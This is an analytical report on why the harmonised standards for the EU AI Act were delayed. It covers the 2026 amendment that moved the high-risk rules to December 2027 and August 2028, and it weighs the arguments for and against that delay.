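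| Comments | The committee answers the comments and revises the text | From January 2026 |
| Formal vote | National bodies accept or reject the final text | Closed on 11 June 2026 |
| Publication | CEN and CENELEC adopt and publish the standard | Summer 2026 |
| Commission check | Officials compare the standard with the law and the request | Until October 2026 |
| Reference | The Official Journal lists the standard, which creates the presumption of conformity | 14 October 2026 |

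The early dates come from adamleonsmith, the vote's closing date comes from the catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and the last date comes from Digital Policy Alert.

A committee reaches consensus when it has tried to resolve objections and no important group still firmly opposes the text, even if some members disagree. Requiring consensus makes the result easier to accept, but it also lets a few determined experts hold up a clause for months.

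The European Commission attends the meetings without a vote and doesn't write any of the text. Its power comes from checking the finished standard. It described its checklist in a February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Among other things, a standard must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests must be reproducible. A clause requiring providers to test "a sufficient number of cases" would presumably fail. Even after the Commission publishes a standard's reference, the Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference.

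### Two missed deadlines and a shortcut

The request of May 2023, M/593, gave CEN and CENELEC until April 2025. It covered ten subjects: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. They missed the deadline. In June 2025 the Commission replaced the request with M/613, which moved the deadline to August 2025, and they missed that too.

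The second deadline was never realistic. A public enquiry takes 12 weeks, so even a draft that entered it in mid-June would have been open for comments until early September, and would still have needed revision, a vote and publication. EN 18286, the first draft standard for the Act to reach public enquiry, did so two months after the second deadline.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in the enquiry could skip the formal vote. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) reports that the committee also paused new work.

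Without a formal vote, the committee deals with the enquiry's comments only in the next version of the standard. If an equality body pointed out in the enquiry that a bias test missed people with disabilities, the flawed test could still become the official one for a few years. EN 18286 went through a formal vote anyway.

### Why the drafting took so long

The committee started work before it knew what the law would require. The European Commission acknowledges in its 2025 request that the 2023 request was about the proposal and not the final Act. The proposal, for example, demanded data "free of errors" without qualification, so a data standard written to match it would have been wrong by the time the law passed. EN 18286 became a formal project only in October 2024, 17 months after the 2023 request and six months before the first deadline.

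A dispute about international standards took up part of that time. ISO and IEC, the worldwide counterparts of CEN and CENELEC, had published ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI in December 2023, and companies already using it wanted Europe to adopt it. The Commission ruled that it was unsuitable for Article 17 because its idea of risk and its overall objective were fundamentally different from the Act's. In ISO's management standards, risk relates to an organisation's objectives, which can include its reputation or profits, whereas the AI Act is concerned with harm to other people. A bank could therefore manage its own risks well while its credit model treated customers unfairly.

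A standard like ISO/IEC 42001 also lets an organisation choose from a list of controls, which a harmonised standard is not allowed to do, according to adamleonsmith. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 5* (2024) reports that in 2024 the committee declined to develop two other key standards jointly with ISO and IEC. Writing European texts from scratch probably made them fit the law better, but the committee lost the head start that an international text would have given it.

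The Commission asked for standards that protect fundamental rights as well as safety, an unusual subject for standards bodies and one with far less settled practice. Engineers can measure how quickly a robot arm stops and agree on a limit, but they have no comparable way to decide how much more often a hiring tool may reject women, and it is doubtful that they should decide this. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023) warned before the first request that standards bodies seemed to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, and the children's rights group 5Rights now take part, which supplies some of the missing expertise. The question of legitimacy remains, and more points of view can make consensus slower to reach.

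CEN and CENELEC don't employ the experts who write the drafts. Most do the work alongside another job, usually on their employer's time, and the committee can't simply tell them to work faster. In slides for the Council of the EU, the committee asked national bodies to send high-quality comments that reflected a national consensus, and to support newly appointed experts. The request suggests that some comments took up more time than they were worth. But volunteers also write standards for lifts and toys, so relying on them explains why the process is generally slow better than it explains why the AI standards missed their deadlines by so much.

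The Commission's review of the draft standards also created work. In February 2025 about a dozen officials went through every draft and found problems with the level of technical detail, the structure and scope of the standards, and the way they fitted together. The first deadline was two months away, which was far too little time to fix these problems. It would still be unfair to blame the review for the delay, because finding the problems in 2027 would have been worse. Providers get no presumption of conformity from a standard that the Commission refuses to reference.

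The late start seems to be the main cause of EN 18286's delay. The standard took two years from project approval to its reference, about as long as the 23 months the Commission had originally allowed for delivery. If the committee could have begun in May 2023 with a final law, it might have been only a little late. The late start explains the delays to the other standards less well, since most are still unfinished. They cover harder subjects, such as bias and human oversight, where disagreements about substance are probably larger.

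The deadlines were also short compared with the average time for developing a standard, which the Commission puts at six years, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). At that pace, standards begun at the first request would be finished in 2029.

### Industry's influence and the Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21, Kroet reported in January 2025. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55% of the total. Civil society representatives made up 9%. Microsoft and IBM had four members each.

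The Commission gave the Ombudsman a very different account, citing a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts.

Both figures could be accurate, since the questionnaire covered the working groups and its "independents" may include consultants whom the campaigners counted with business. Outsiders can't check because the list of members isn't public. The Commission can't easily check either, because the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them.

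Even with a majority, companies couldn't decide the outcome alone, because national bodies do the voting. But people who can attend every drafting meeting can shape the text long before a vote, and large companies can afford to send them. To provide some balance, the EU gives the trade union confederation an average of €366,000 a year and the consumer group ANEC €1.37 million, but these sums cover all their work on standards, of which AI is only a part. A small-business organisation chairs the group that drafts the standards on risk and quality management, so large companies don't hold every influential post.

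The campaign group complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, make consultants name their clients, and apply rules like those for its own expert groups. The Commission replied that those rules require members to have no conflict of interest, so they would exclude any expert whose employer makes AI systems. That is a good reason not to adopt the rules in full, but it doesn't justify keeping the employers' names secret, since disclosing them would exclude nobody.

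The Commission argued against disclosing the minutes and drafts. It said that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal lists it, and that until then there can be no overriding public interest in disclosure. It also said publication would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho noted that the EU's Court of Justice had ordered access to finished standards but hadn't ruled on the preparatory documents.

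The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. Her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) concludes that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She still encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency, and made a series of suggestions.

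The finding clears the Commission of misconduct, but the critics' practical complaint remains. A tenants' group that wants to influence the standard on bias can comment during the enquiry, after the main choices have been made. If the formal vote is then skipped, the group's comments have to wait for the next edition.

There is little evidence that industry influence caused the delay. Large providers had mixed incentives, because early standards would make compliance easier but missing standards were a strong argument for postponing the law.

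### Where the other standards stand

The table shows the remaining drafts, mostly as Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, lists them.

| Subject | Draft | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Probably reached public enquiry in the first half of 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Probably reached public enquiry in the first half of 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | In development |
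| Data quality | prEN 18284 | In development |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
| Accuracy and robustness | A general standard, and prEN 18281 for computer vision | In development |
| Conformity assessment | A separate standard | In development |

An earlier Portail Qualité sheet, from November 2025, listed logging, transparency and human oversight in a single draft. The committee has since split them, which probably helped logging move ahead, because it is the most technical of the three.

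The status of the first two drafts, on logging and cybersecurity, is inferred from the Slovenian standards body's editions of them, dated 1 July 2026 in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026) and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026). Slovenia's edition of the quality management draft was dated about two months after that draft's enquiry began. If the gap was the same for the first two drafts, their enquiries would have opened around the end of April. It is unclear whether any other draft has entered enquiry.

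### Whether they can be ready by December 2027

EN 18286 needed 349 days from the start of its enquiry to its reference in the Official Journal:

- 84 days for the enquiry;
- 140 days for answering comments and holding the formal vote;
- 125 days for publication and the Commission's check.

The high-risk rules for listed uses begin on 2 December 2027, so a draft standard would have to enter enquiry by 18 December 2026, 349 days earlier, to get its reference in time. For the product rules, which begin on 2 August 2028, the deadline would be 19 August 2027.

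| Start of the enquiry | Reference at the pace of EN 18286 | Compared with 2 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| End of April 2026 (the estimate for logging and cybersecurity) | Mid-April 2027 | More than seven months early |
| 1 July 2026 (the latest plausible date for those two) | Mid-June 2027 | More than five months early |
| 18 December 2026 | 2 December 2027 | On the day |
| 1 February 2027 | 16 January 2028 | Six weeks late |

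The standards on logging and cybersecurity should therefore be ready, unless the committee has to rewrite them. The outlook for the other subjects is worse, because a reference on the day the rules begin would be of little use. The Porto firm with the credit model needs time to apply a new standard on bias before it can sell a compliant product. If it needs six months, the enquiry should have begun by 18 June 2026, and perhaps only the logging and cybersecurity drafts met that date.

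One standard is a weak basis for a forecast. Later drafts could be faster, since they may skip the formal vote and the Commission now has experience checking them. If that saved two months, a draft could enter enquiry as late as mid-February 2027. But quality management was probably one of the easier subjects. A draft on bias or human oversight will probably attract more comments, and if national bodies rejected it in the enquiry, the committee would have to revise it, which would add months.

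Some of the remaining standards will probably not be ready by December 2027, or will arrive too late for most providers to use. Any draft that hasn't finished its enquiry can no longer meet the late 2026 target that CEN and CENELEC set in October 2025. A provider that has to comply without a standard can use the public drafts as a guide, but following them doesn't give it a presumption of conformity.

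By October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. EN 18286 received its reference 41 months after the first request for standards. At that pace, if the Commission requested model standards in January 2027, the first would receive its reference in June 2030.

### Common specifications and the plan for faster standards

Under Article 41 of the AI Act, the Commission may adopt common specifications if the standards bodies miss their deadline and no reference to a harmonised standard is likely to be published within a reasonable time. These specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard.

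The missed-deadline condition for common specifications has been met since 2025. But in February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it wasn't planning any and might issue guidance to fill the gaps instead. It said it would reconsider if it found the finished standards unsatisfactory. The Commission has some reason to hesitate. Common specifications on bias would raise the same hard questions as the standard, with fewer experts to answer them. The volunteers on JTC 21 might also lose interest if the Commission wrote a rival text.

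Guidance is a poor substitute for standards, though, because following it gives providers no presumption of conformity. This matters most to providers of biometric systems, such as the face recognition company in Brno, because they can't assess their own products without standards or common specifications.

Waiting for finished standards before deciding is also risky, because if the Commission rejected one in October 2027, it would have two months to write a replacement. It would do better to choose one or two subjects early in 2027, such as data and human oversight, and begin common specifications for them if the draft standards still hadn't entered enquiry. This work would still be useful if the standards then arrived, since officials need to know what a good text looks like to check one.

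In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new law on standard-setting in general. According to EUbusiness, it would set clearer deadlines, clarify when common specifications may fill a gap and let companies use interim documents to support conformity until the full standard is finished. The Commission expects these changes to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. The proposal would also strengthen the duty to involve small firms, civil society and academics, and make standards developed under EU law free to read. OpenForum Europe, a group that works on open technology, welcomed the proposal's publication (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*).

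Interim documents would help most with the AI Act, because a provider could rely on an almost finished text. But the Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the law, and the committee would then have to adapt to it. The law is therefore unlikely to help with any standard that providers need by December 2027.

### Late guidelines, a late Code and late authorities

The Commission missed deadlines of its own. It had until 2 February 2026 to issue guidelines on which systems are high-risk, six months before the original start date for the high-risk rules, 2 August. It published a draft on 19 May, 75 days before that date, and the extended consultation closed only ten days before it. A company that had waited for the guidelines couldn't have classified its product, met the requirements and finished a conformity assessment by 2 August. The guidelines needed no vote by national standards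 bodies, so the slow process for making standards doesn't explain their delay.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models was due by 2 May 2025 and came out on 10 July, 23 days before the duties it covers took effect. This delay did less damage because fines for model providers started a year after the duties, and large developers already followed many of the practices in the Code. The experts who wrote the Code began in the autumn of 2024 and finished in less than a year, while the committee took two years over EN 18286. The experts could work faster because they didn't have to win a vote among 34 national bodies.

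Member states had to appoint their authorities by 2 August 2025, and several missed the deadline. The European Parliament briefing lists the establishment of national governance and missing standards among the problems that the 2026 amendment was meant to address. Appointing an authority usually takes a national law, a budget and an agreement among regulators, who may compete for the role or try to avoid it. The exact date of a country's compliance is also hard to determine, because a government can announce its choice long before parliament gives the authority any powers.

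A missing authority causes fewer problems for providers than a missing standard, since most providers assess their own systems and don't need permission. The absence of an authority is worse for the people those systems affect, who have nowhere to complain. It also delays the designation of notified bodies. A manufacturer can use a notified body in another member state, but if several countries are late, the few bodies that exist will have long waiting lists.

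## How the deadlines were moved, and the dispute over it

By April 2025 the standards for the AI Act had been delayed to 2026. The European Commission was still saying it might offer "alternative solutions" to help companies comply, Kroet reported in *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed* (2025). Less than seven months later, the Commission proposed moving the deadlines instead.

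### Calls for a pause

The campaign for lighter rules had origins beyond the standards. In September 2024, less than six weeks after the Act entered into force, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on the EU's competitiveness. It listed heavy regulation as one reason European technology companies trail American ones. The Commission then promised to reduce the burden of its rules on business. In February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance attacked "excessive" EU regulation, according to Space Daily.

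Governments took up the idea of a pause on 6 June 2025, when ministers met in Luxembourg. Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation* reports that Poland, which then chaired the Council, promoted a "stop-the-clock" mechanism for parts of the Act. The Czech Republic proposed a two-year pause, according to Bertuzzi's *EU’s Virkkunen doesn't 'rule out' postponing parts of the AI Act* (2025). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, answered that "we should not rule out postponing some parts" if standards and guidelines were late, as quoted in CADE's *EU tech chief Virkkunen opens door to AI act implementation delays* (2025). The US Chamber of Commerce backed the Polish idea the same day. Writing for the Chamber, Helzer and Torres (2025) said the Act's duties were unclear and its demands penalised small businesses.

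Later that month Ulf Kristersson of Sweden became the first head of government to call for a pause. He called the rules "confusing" because they were taking effect without common standards, according to Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure* (2025). He also warned that Europe could fall behind technologically, as Biometric Update's *Should the EU put a pause on rolling out the AI Act* reports.

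In the best-known appeal, a letter of 3 July, chief executives of large European companies asked for a two-year pause. RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to 'stop the clock' on AI Act* lists 50 signatories, including Airbus, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and the model developer Mistral, plus a few industry associations. Kroet's *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (2025) reports that the request covered both the high-risk rules, then 13 months away, and the duties for general-purpose models, due to start in 30 days. The signatories said the pause would give companies time to prepare and lawmakers time to simplify the rules further.

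### A refusal that left room for a delay

The Commission turned them down the next day. "There is no stop the clock," its spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists, and no grace period or pause either. The refusal seems less final in the transcript, the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), than it did in the headlines. Regnier said the Commission had to enforce the deadlines because they were in the law. But the Commission can also propose to change a law, and in the same answer he mentioned a simplification package planned for later in the year.

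A journalist then reminded Regnier of an interview Virkkunen had given that week. According to the journalist, she had said that the Commission would decide on a pause in August and that companies should have a year to comply once the standards were final. Regnier didn't contradict this account, although the Commission had ruled out a pause that same day.

On 9 July, 43 associations, including the digital rights network EDRi and the consumer organisation BEUC, asked the Commission not to delay or reopen the Act, according to Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*. The duties for general-purpose models started on time in August, but the standards bodies missed their second deadline the same month.

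On 10 November, nine days before the Commission proposed the delay, Table.Media's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) reported that the draft package contained no shift in the AI rules. The package included more than one law, so the report may have covered only the part on data.

### A start date that depended on the Commission

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of support for companies. The rules for listed uses would apply six months after the Commission decided that enough support was available, and the rules for products twelve months after. If no decision came in time, the rules would start anyway on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

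| Date of the Commission's decision | Start for listed uses | Start for products |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | 1 June 2027 | 1 December 2027 |
| 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 1 March 2028 |
| 1 July 2027 | 2 December 2027, the final date | 1 July 2028 |
| No decision | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The idea is sensible in principle, because people would be protected sooner if standards arrived early. But the proposal was vague about what counted as enough support. Support "may include" harmonised standards, common specifications and Commission guidelines, so the Commission could arguably have started the countdown to the deadline with guidelines alone, or waited for standards on all ten subjects.

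Laura Caroli, who worked on the original Act for the European Parliament, pointed out that if the rules start when the standards are ready, a company that wants a late start has a reason to slow the standards down. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli (2025) wrote that she would do this in a company's place. Companies hold many of the seats on the committee that drafts the standards, so the risk was real, though there was no sign that anyone was already doing this.

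A movable date would also have made it harder for companies to plan products. The Porto firm with the credit model might have budgeted for December 2027 and then learned in January that its deadline was July. SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025) warned that the uncertain timing could make the rules more complex. EDRi objected to the movable date because it delayed protection without a clear timeline, according to EPR's *European Commission AI Act simplification package*.

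The Parliament and the Council removed the mechanism that could have started the rules earlier, but kept its final dates. In the recitals of the 2026 amendment, they cite legal certainty and the wish to avoid further delays. An earlier start was unlikely. The Commission would have had to decide before 2 June 2027 to bring the rules for listed uses forward by even a day, and most of the standards will probably still be missing then. With fixed dates, the rules also start even if the standards never arrive.

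### From proposal to law in eight months

The Commission made its proposal 256 days before the original deadline of 2 August 2026. Caroli thought it reckless to put the delay into a larger package, because the old rules might take effect for a few months before the new ones replaced them. She pointed to a similar package on sustainability rules, on which the Parliament had taken almost nine months just to agree its negotiating position. The Commission could have proposed a separate "quick fix" that only changed the dates, which she believed the Parliament and the Council could have passed in a couple of months.

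Her warning was reasonable, though the negotiators reached a deal in time. Talks between the institutions began on 26 March 2026, with a deal planned for 28 April (Shadow AI Watch, 2026). Both sides had already adopted positions with December 2027 and August 2028 as the new dates, so they were probably negotiating mostly over the rest of the package. On 5 May, seven chief executives, including those of Mistral, SAP and Siemens, published another appeal for lighter rules (The Stack). The negotiators reached agreement on 7 May, according to *EU AI Act omnibus reprieve comes with new teeth* (thesolai, 2026).

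The final law differs from the proposal in more than the start date:

| Subject | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| AI in machinery | Directly under the AI Act, as before | Under machinery law, with matching requirements |
| Register entry for systems that claim an exemption | Abolished | Kept, in a shorter form |
| Use of sensitive data to find bias | Where necessary | Where strictly necessary |
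| AI literacy | Companies lose the duty; the Commission and governments encourage training | Companies keep a weaker duty |
| Extra time for older generators to mark content | Six months | Four months |
| AI-made intimate images without consent and child abuse material | No new ban | Two new bans |
| The AI Office's powers over AI systems | For the Commission to specify later | In the law itself |

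Manufacturers gained the change on machinery, which wasn't in the Commission's text. They also gained a narrower definition of a safety component and a new way to avoid duplicate rules. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where the safety law for a product such as a toy or medical device already protects people at least as well as a duty in the AI Act. It may then limit that duty, provided the overall level of protection doesn't fall.

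People who worried about weaker safeguards won most of the other disputes. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) credits the Parliament with the new bans and says that the Parliament and the Council together restored the stricter test for sensitive data. Caroli had predicted a fight over both the data and the register. She couldn't see how entering nine points of basic information in the register would hold back European industry, and the lawmakers apparently agreed.

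The European Parliament reports that it approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, more than a quarter of those who took part. The delay and the ban on nudification apps were in the same text, so members who wanted only the ban couldn't vote for it separately. That may explain some of the abstentions, but it can't be confirmed from the totals. The Council approved the deal on 29 June, though the European Union's Official Journal gives no count of its vote. The law was published in the Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, six days before the original deadline.

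### The argument for more time

Supporters of the delay argued that companies couldn't reasonably show compliance without standards, and that forcing them to try would waste money. Suppose the Porto firm had tested its credit model in spring 2026 with a bias measure it chose itself. If the later standard called for a different measure, the firm would have to repeat the tests and rewrite the documentation, or give up the presumption of conformity. The amendment's recitals say that keeping the old date risked a significant rise in costs for reasons like this. IAPP's *Potential EU AI Act pause opens new questions* (2025) quotes Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, as saying companies "need to know what it is they have to adhere to". He thought a delay was acceptable but warned of its dangers.

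Caroli answers that standards are voluntary, so the Act can apply without them, but that authorities are legally necessary because nobody can enforce the rules without them. She therefore considers the member states' slowness an even larger factor than the missing standards. This is awkward for the governments, which asked for more time partly because of a delay that governments had caused.

Her point holds for the firm in Porto, which assesses its own product whether or not a standard exists, but not for the face recognition company in Brno. Without standards, that company needs a notified body, and one may not have been available in August 2026. Many makers of regulated products would have faced the same problem. The practical case for a delay was therefore strong for biometric systems and products, and weaker for the hiring, credit and education tools that most people are likely to meet.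 Lawmakers could have postponed the rules only for providers that needed an outside assessor. That would have complicated the timetable but kept the original date for seven of the eight areas of listed uses.

How much money the delay saves is unclear. The European Commission estimated that its whole proposal could save €297 million to €433 million. It did no impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical and left no real options to compare. Caroli accepts that there was no time for a proper assessment but disputes that the changes were technical, because lawmakers had fought over several of them in the original negotiations. There were also obvious options to compare, including a shorter delay.

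Companies mostly welcomed the result. The European AI Forum, which had signed the July letter, said in *Digital Omnibus strengthens European AI companies* (2025) that the proposal included many of the changes the group had called for. Banks, which use AI to score borrowers, also welcomed the delay, according to Clancy's *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (2026).

### The argument against

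The delay leaves people without the Act's protection for longer. Someone whom a hiring tool rejects in 2027 can still rely on discrimination and data protection law, but the Act won't yet have required the tool's provider to test it for bias or write instructions for overseeing it. The European Commission didn't expect its proposal to change the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the proposal changed neither the requirements nor which systems they cover. That reasoning leaves out the people whom a tool rejects during the 16-month delay, when the requirements don't yet apply.

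For some systems the delay is much longer than 16 months, because of the exemption for systems already on sale. Suppose a company released a benefits tool for town halls in September 2026. The old dates would have required it to comply immediately, but under the new ones it counts as an older system intended for public authorities and has until 2 August 2030, nearly four years later. At the error rate in the Slovenian town's pilot, with no special treatment for seasonal workers, one town's tool would wrongly recommend about 375 refusals in that time. A hiring tool released on the same day with only private customers may never have to comply.

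This is the most serious objection to the delay, and lawmakers could have addressed it and still kept the new start dates. They could have left the exemption's cut-off at 2 August 2026 and required every system released after that day to comply once the rules began. Providers would have known well in advance that they had to prepare. Instead, every system released before December 2027 can gain the exemption, including those that providers have only just started working on.

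The delay also puts companies that prepared on time at a disadvantage to those that waited. A provider that hired staff and rebuilt its model for August 2026 has already paid those costs, while a competitor can sell an untested product until December 2027 and then keep selling it unchanged. The prepared company's spending is still useful, because the duties have hardly changed and, as Lewis Silkin notes, compliance takes considerable time to build up. Being prepared may also help it win careful customers. But it now has less reason to prepare early for the next EU deadline.

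Many critics objected more to reopening a law that hadn't fully taken effect than to the new dates. Armangau (2025), in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, reported that experts and members of the European Parliament regretted the retreat from rules adopted only a year earlier. Caroli found it odd to assume the law wouldn't work, and to simplify it, before anyone had tried it. Jean-Monnet-Saar called the approach piecemeal and said the amendments were hard to interpret even for scholars who had studied the field for years. The Good Lobby (2026) suspects that a law meant to simplify the Act has complicated it further.

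The European Data Protection Board, in which the national data protection authorities sit, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, delivered a formal joint opinion on the proposal on 20 January 2026. One of their criticisms concerned a new EU-level "sandbox", in which companies develop and test AI under the AI Office's supervision. The proposal didn't explicitly require data protection authorities to take part when a test used personal data. The final recitals say the authorities concerned should be involved in such cases.

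### Raposo's objection that the burden remains

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo also opposes the delay, but she thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), she argues that later dates don't fix a badly designed law and that the amendment "gives everyone more time to remain uncertain". Drafters are writing standards for all sectors at once, so a standard that works in healthcare may be close to useless in education. Few assessors can check a product under several laws, and start-ups may remain unsure which procedure applies to them.

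She has the same complaint about sandboxes. Member states now have until August 2027 to open one, a year longer than before. Companies that join still get little in return, because good conduct in a sandbox protects them from fines but not from claims for damages. She does praise the ban on nudification apps, as proof that the EU can identify a specific problem and fix it.

Her argument is strongest on the content of the requirements. A small provider will need the same data checks, documentation and oversight measures in December 2027 as it would have needed in August 2026, with slightly less paperwork, so if those duties are too heavy, the delay won't fix that. She also makes a good point against people who defend every rule in the name of fundamental rights, which is that complicated rules favour companies with enough lawyers to handle them and that authorities may apply such rules inconsistently.

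She is less convincing on standards, because extra time does help there. Six weeks after her article appeared, the standard on quality management gained legal effect, and providers can now rely on it. Her criticism of the computing threshold for the most capable models has little to do with the delay, because the amendment didn't postpone the duties for those models. She objects that only a few leading developers can tell with confidence whether a model crosses the threshold, but they are mostly the ones that need to know.

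Raposo and the civil society groups agree that the delay solves little. She wants lawmakers to make the rules simpler and more favourable to innovation, while the associations that wrote to the Commission in July 2025 wanted the existing rules to apply on time.

### How much the standards explain

People who blame politics for the delay can cite several accounts of political pressure. Mukherjee and Meijer (2025), in *Commission proposes delay to AI Act to 2027 amid 'digital Omnibus' proposal*, used their headline to link the delay to pressure from large technology companies. *European AI FOMO* (Bieker and Nolan, 2026) describes a Commission driven by a fear of missing out on AI, amid worries about competitiveness and security. Bertuzzi mentions that when ministers first discussed a pause, pressure from the US government was mounting and the standards were late.

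The July letter also asked for a pause on the model duties, although those never depended on harmonised standards and a code of practice was about to appear. Its signatories therefore wanted more than time for the standards to arrive. The Commission let the model duties start on time and postponed only the rules for which standards were missing. If political pressure alone had decided the matter, the model duties would have been an obvious target, since American companies and the American government cared about them most.

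The length of the delay also fits the timetable for the standards. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC set a new target of the last quarter of 2026, which was after the original start of the high-risk rules. Virkkunen had reportedly wanted companies to have a year once the standards were final. That year would end in the last quarter of 2027, and the Commission's final date for listed uses was 2 December 2027. This could be a coincidence, particularly as the proposed mechanism would have given companies only six months. Still, the delay is closer to the standards bodies' timetable than to the two years that the executives and the Czech government had asked for.

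The missing standards don't explain why the Commission chose a delay over other remedies. It could have written common specifications, since the standards bodies had missed their deadline, or proposed Caroli's quick fix. In the same package as the new dates, it also tried to abolish register entries and companies' duty on AI literacy, neither of which had anything to do with standards. The proposal begins with the Commission's programme for competitiveness and lighter regulation, and discusses the missing standards only afterwards.

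The Commission's change of position between July and November is harder to explain. The journalists at the July briefing already expected the standards no earlier than the summer of 2026, so the Commission could hardly have thought they would be ready comfortably before the deadline. In the autumn it learned that even the summer was too optimistic. By then it had also consulted businesses and had a simplification package ready in which to include the change.

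If the standards had been finished in 2025, a 16-month delay would probably have failed, because Kristersson, Virkkunen and others had publicly tied their case to the standards and would have needed a new one. Without the push for competitiveness, the EU would still have had to do something about August 2026 because standards and authorities were missing, but a shorter delay or a set of common specifications would have been more likely. The effect of American pressure is the hardest to measure. The pressure came before the proposal and pushed in the same direction, but the Commission, the Parliament and the Council didn't mention it in their reasons for the new dates, and they would have had little to gain by admitting any influence.
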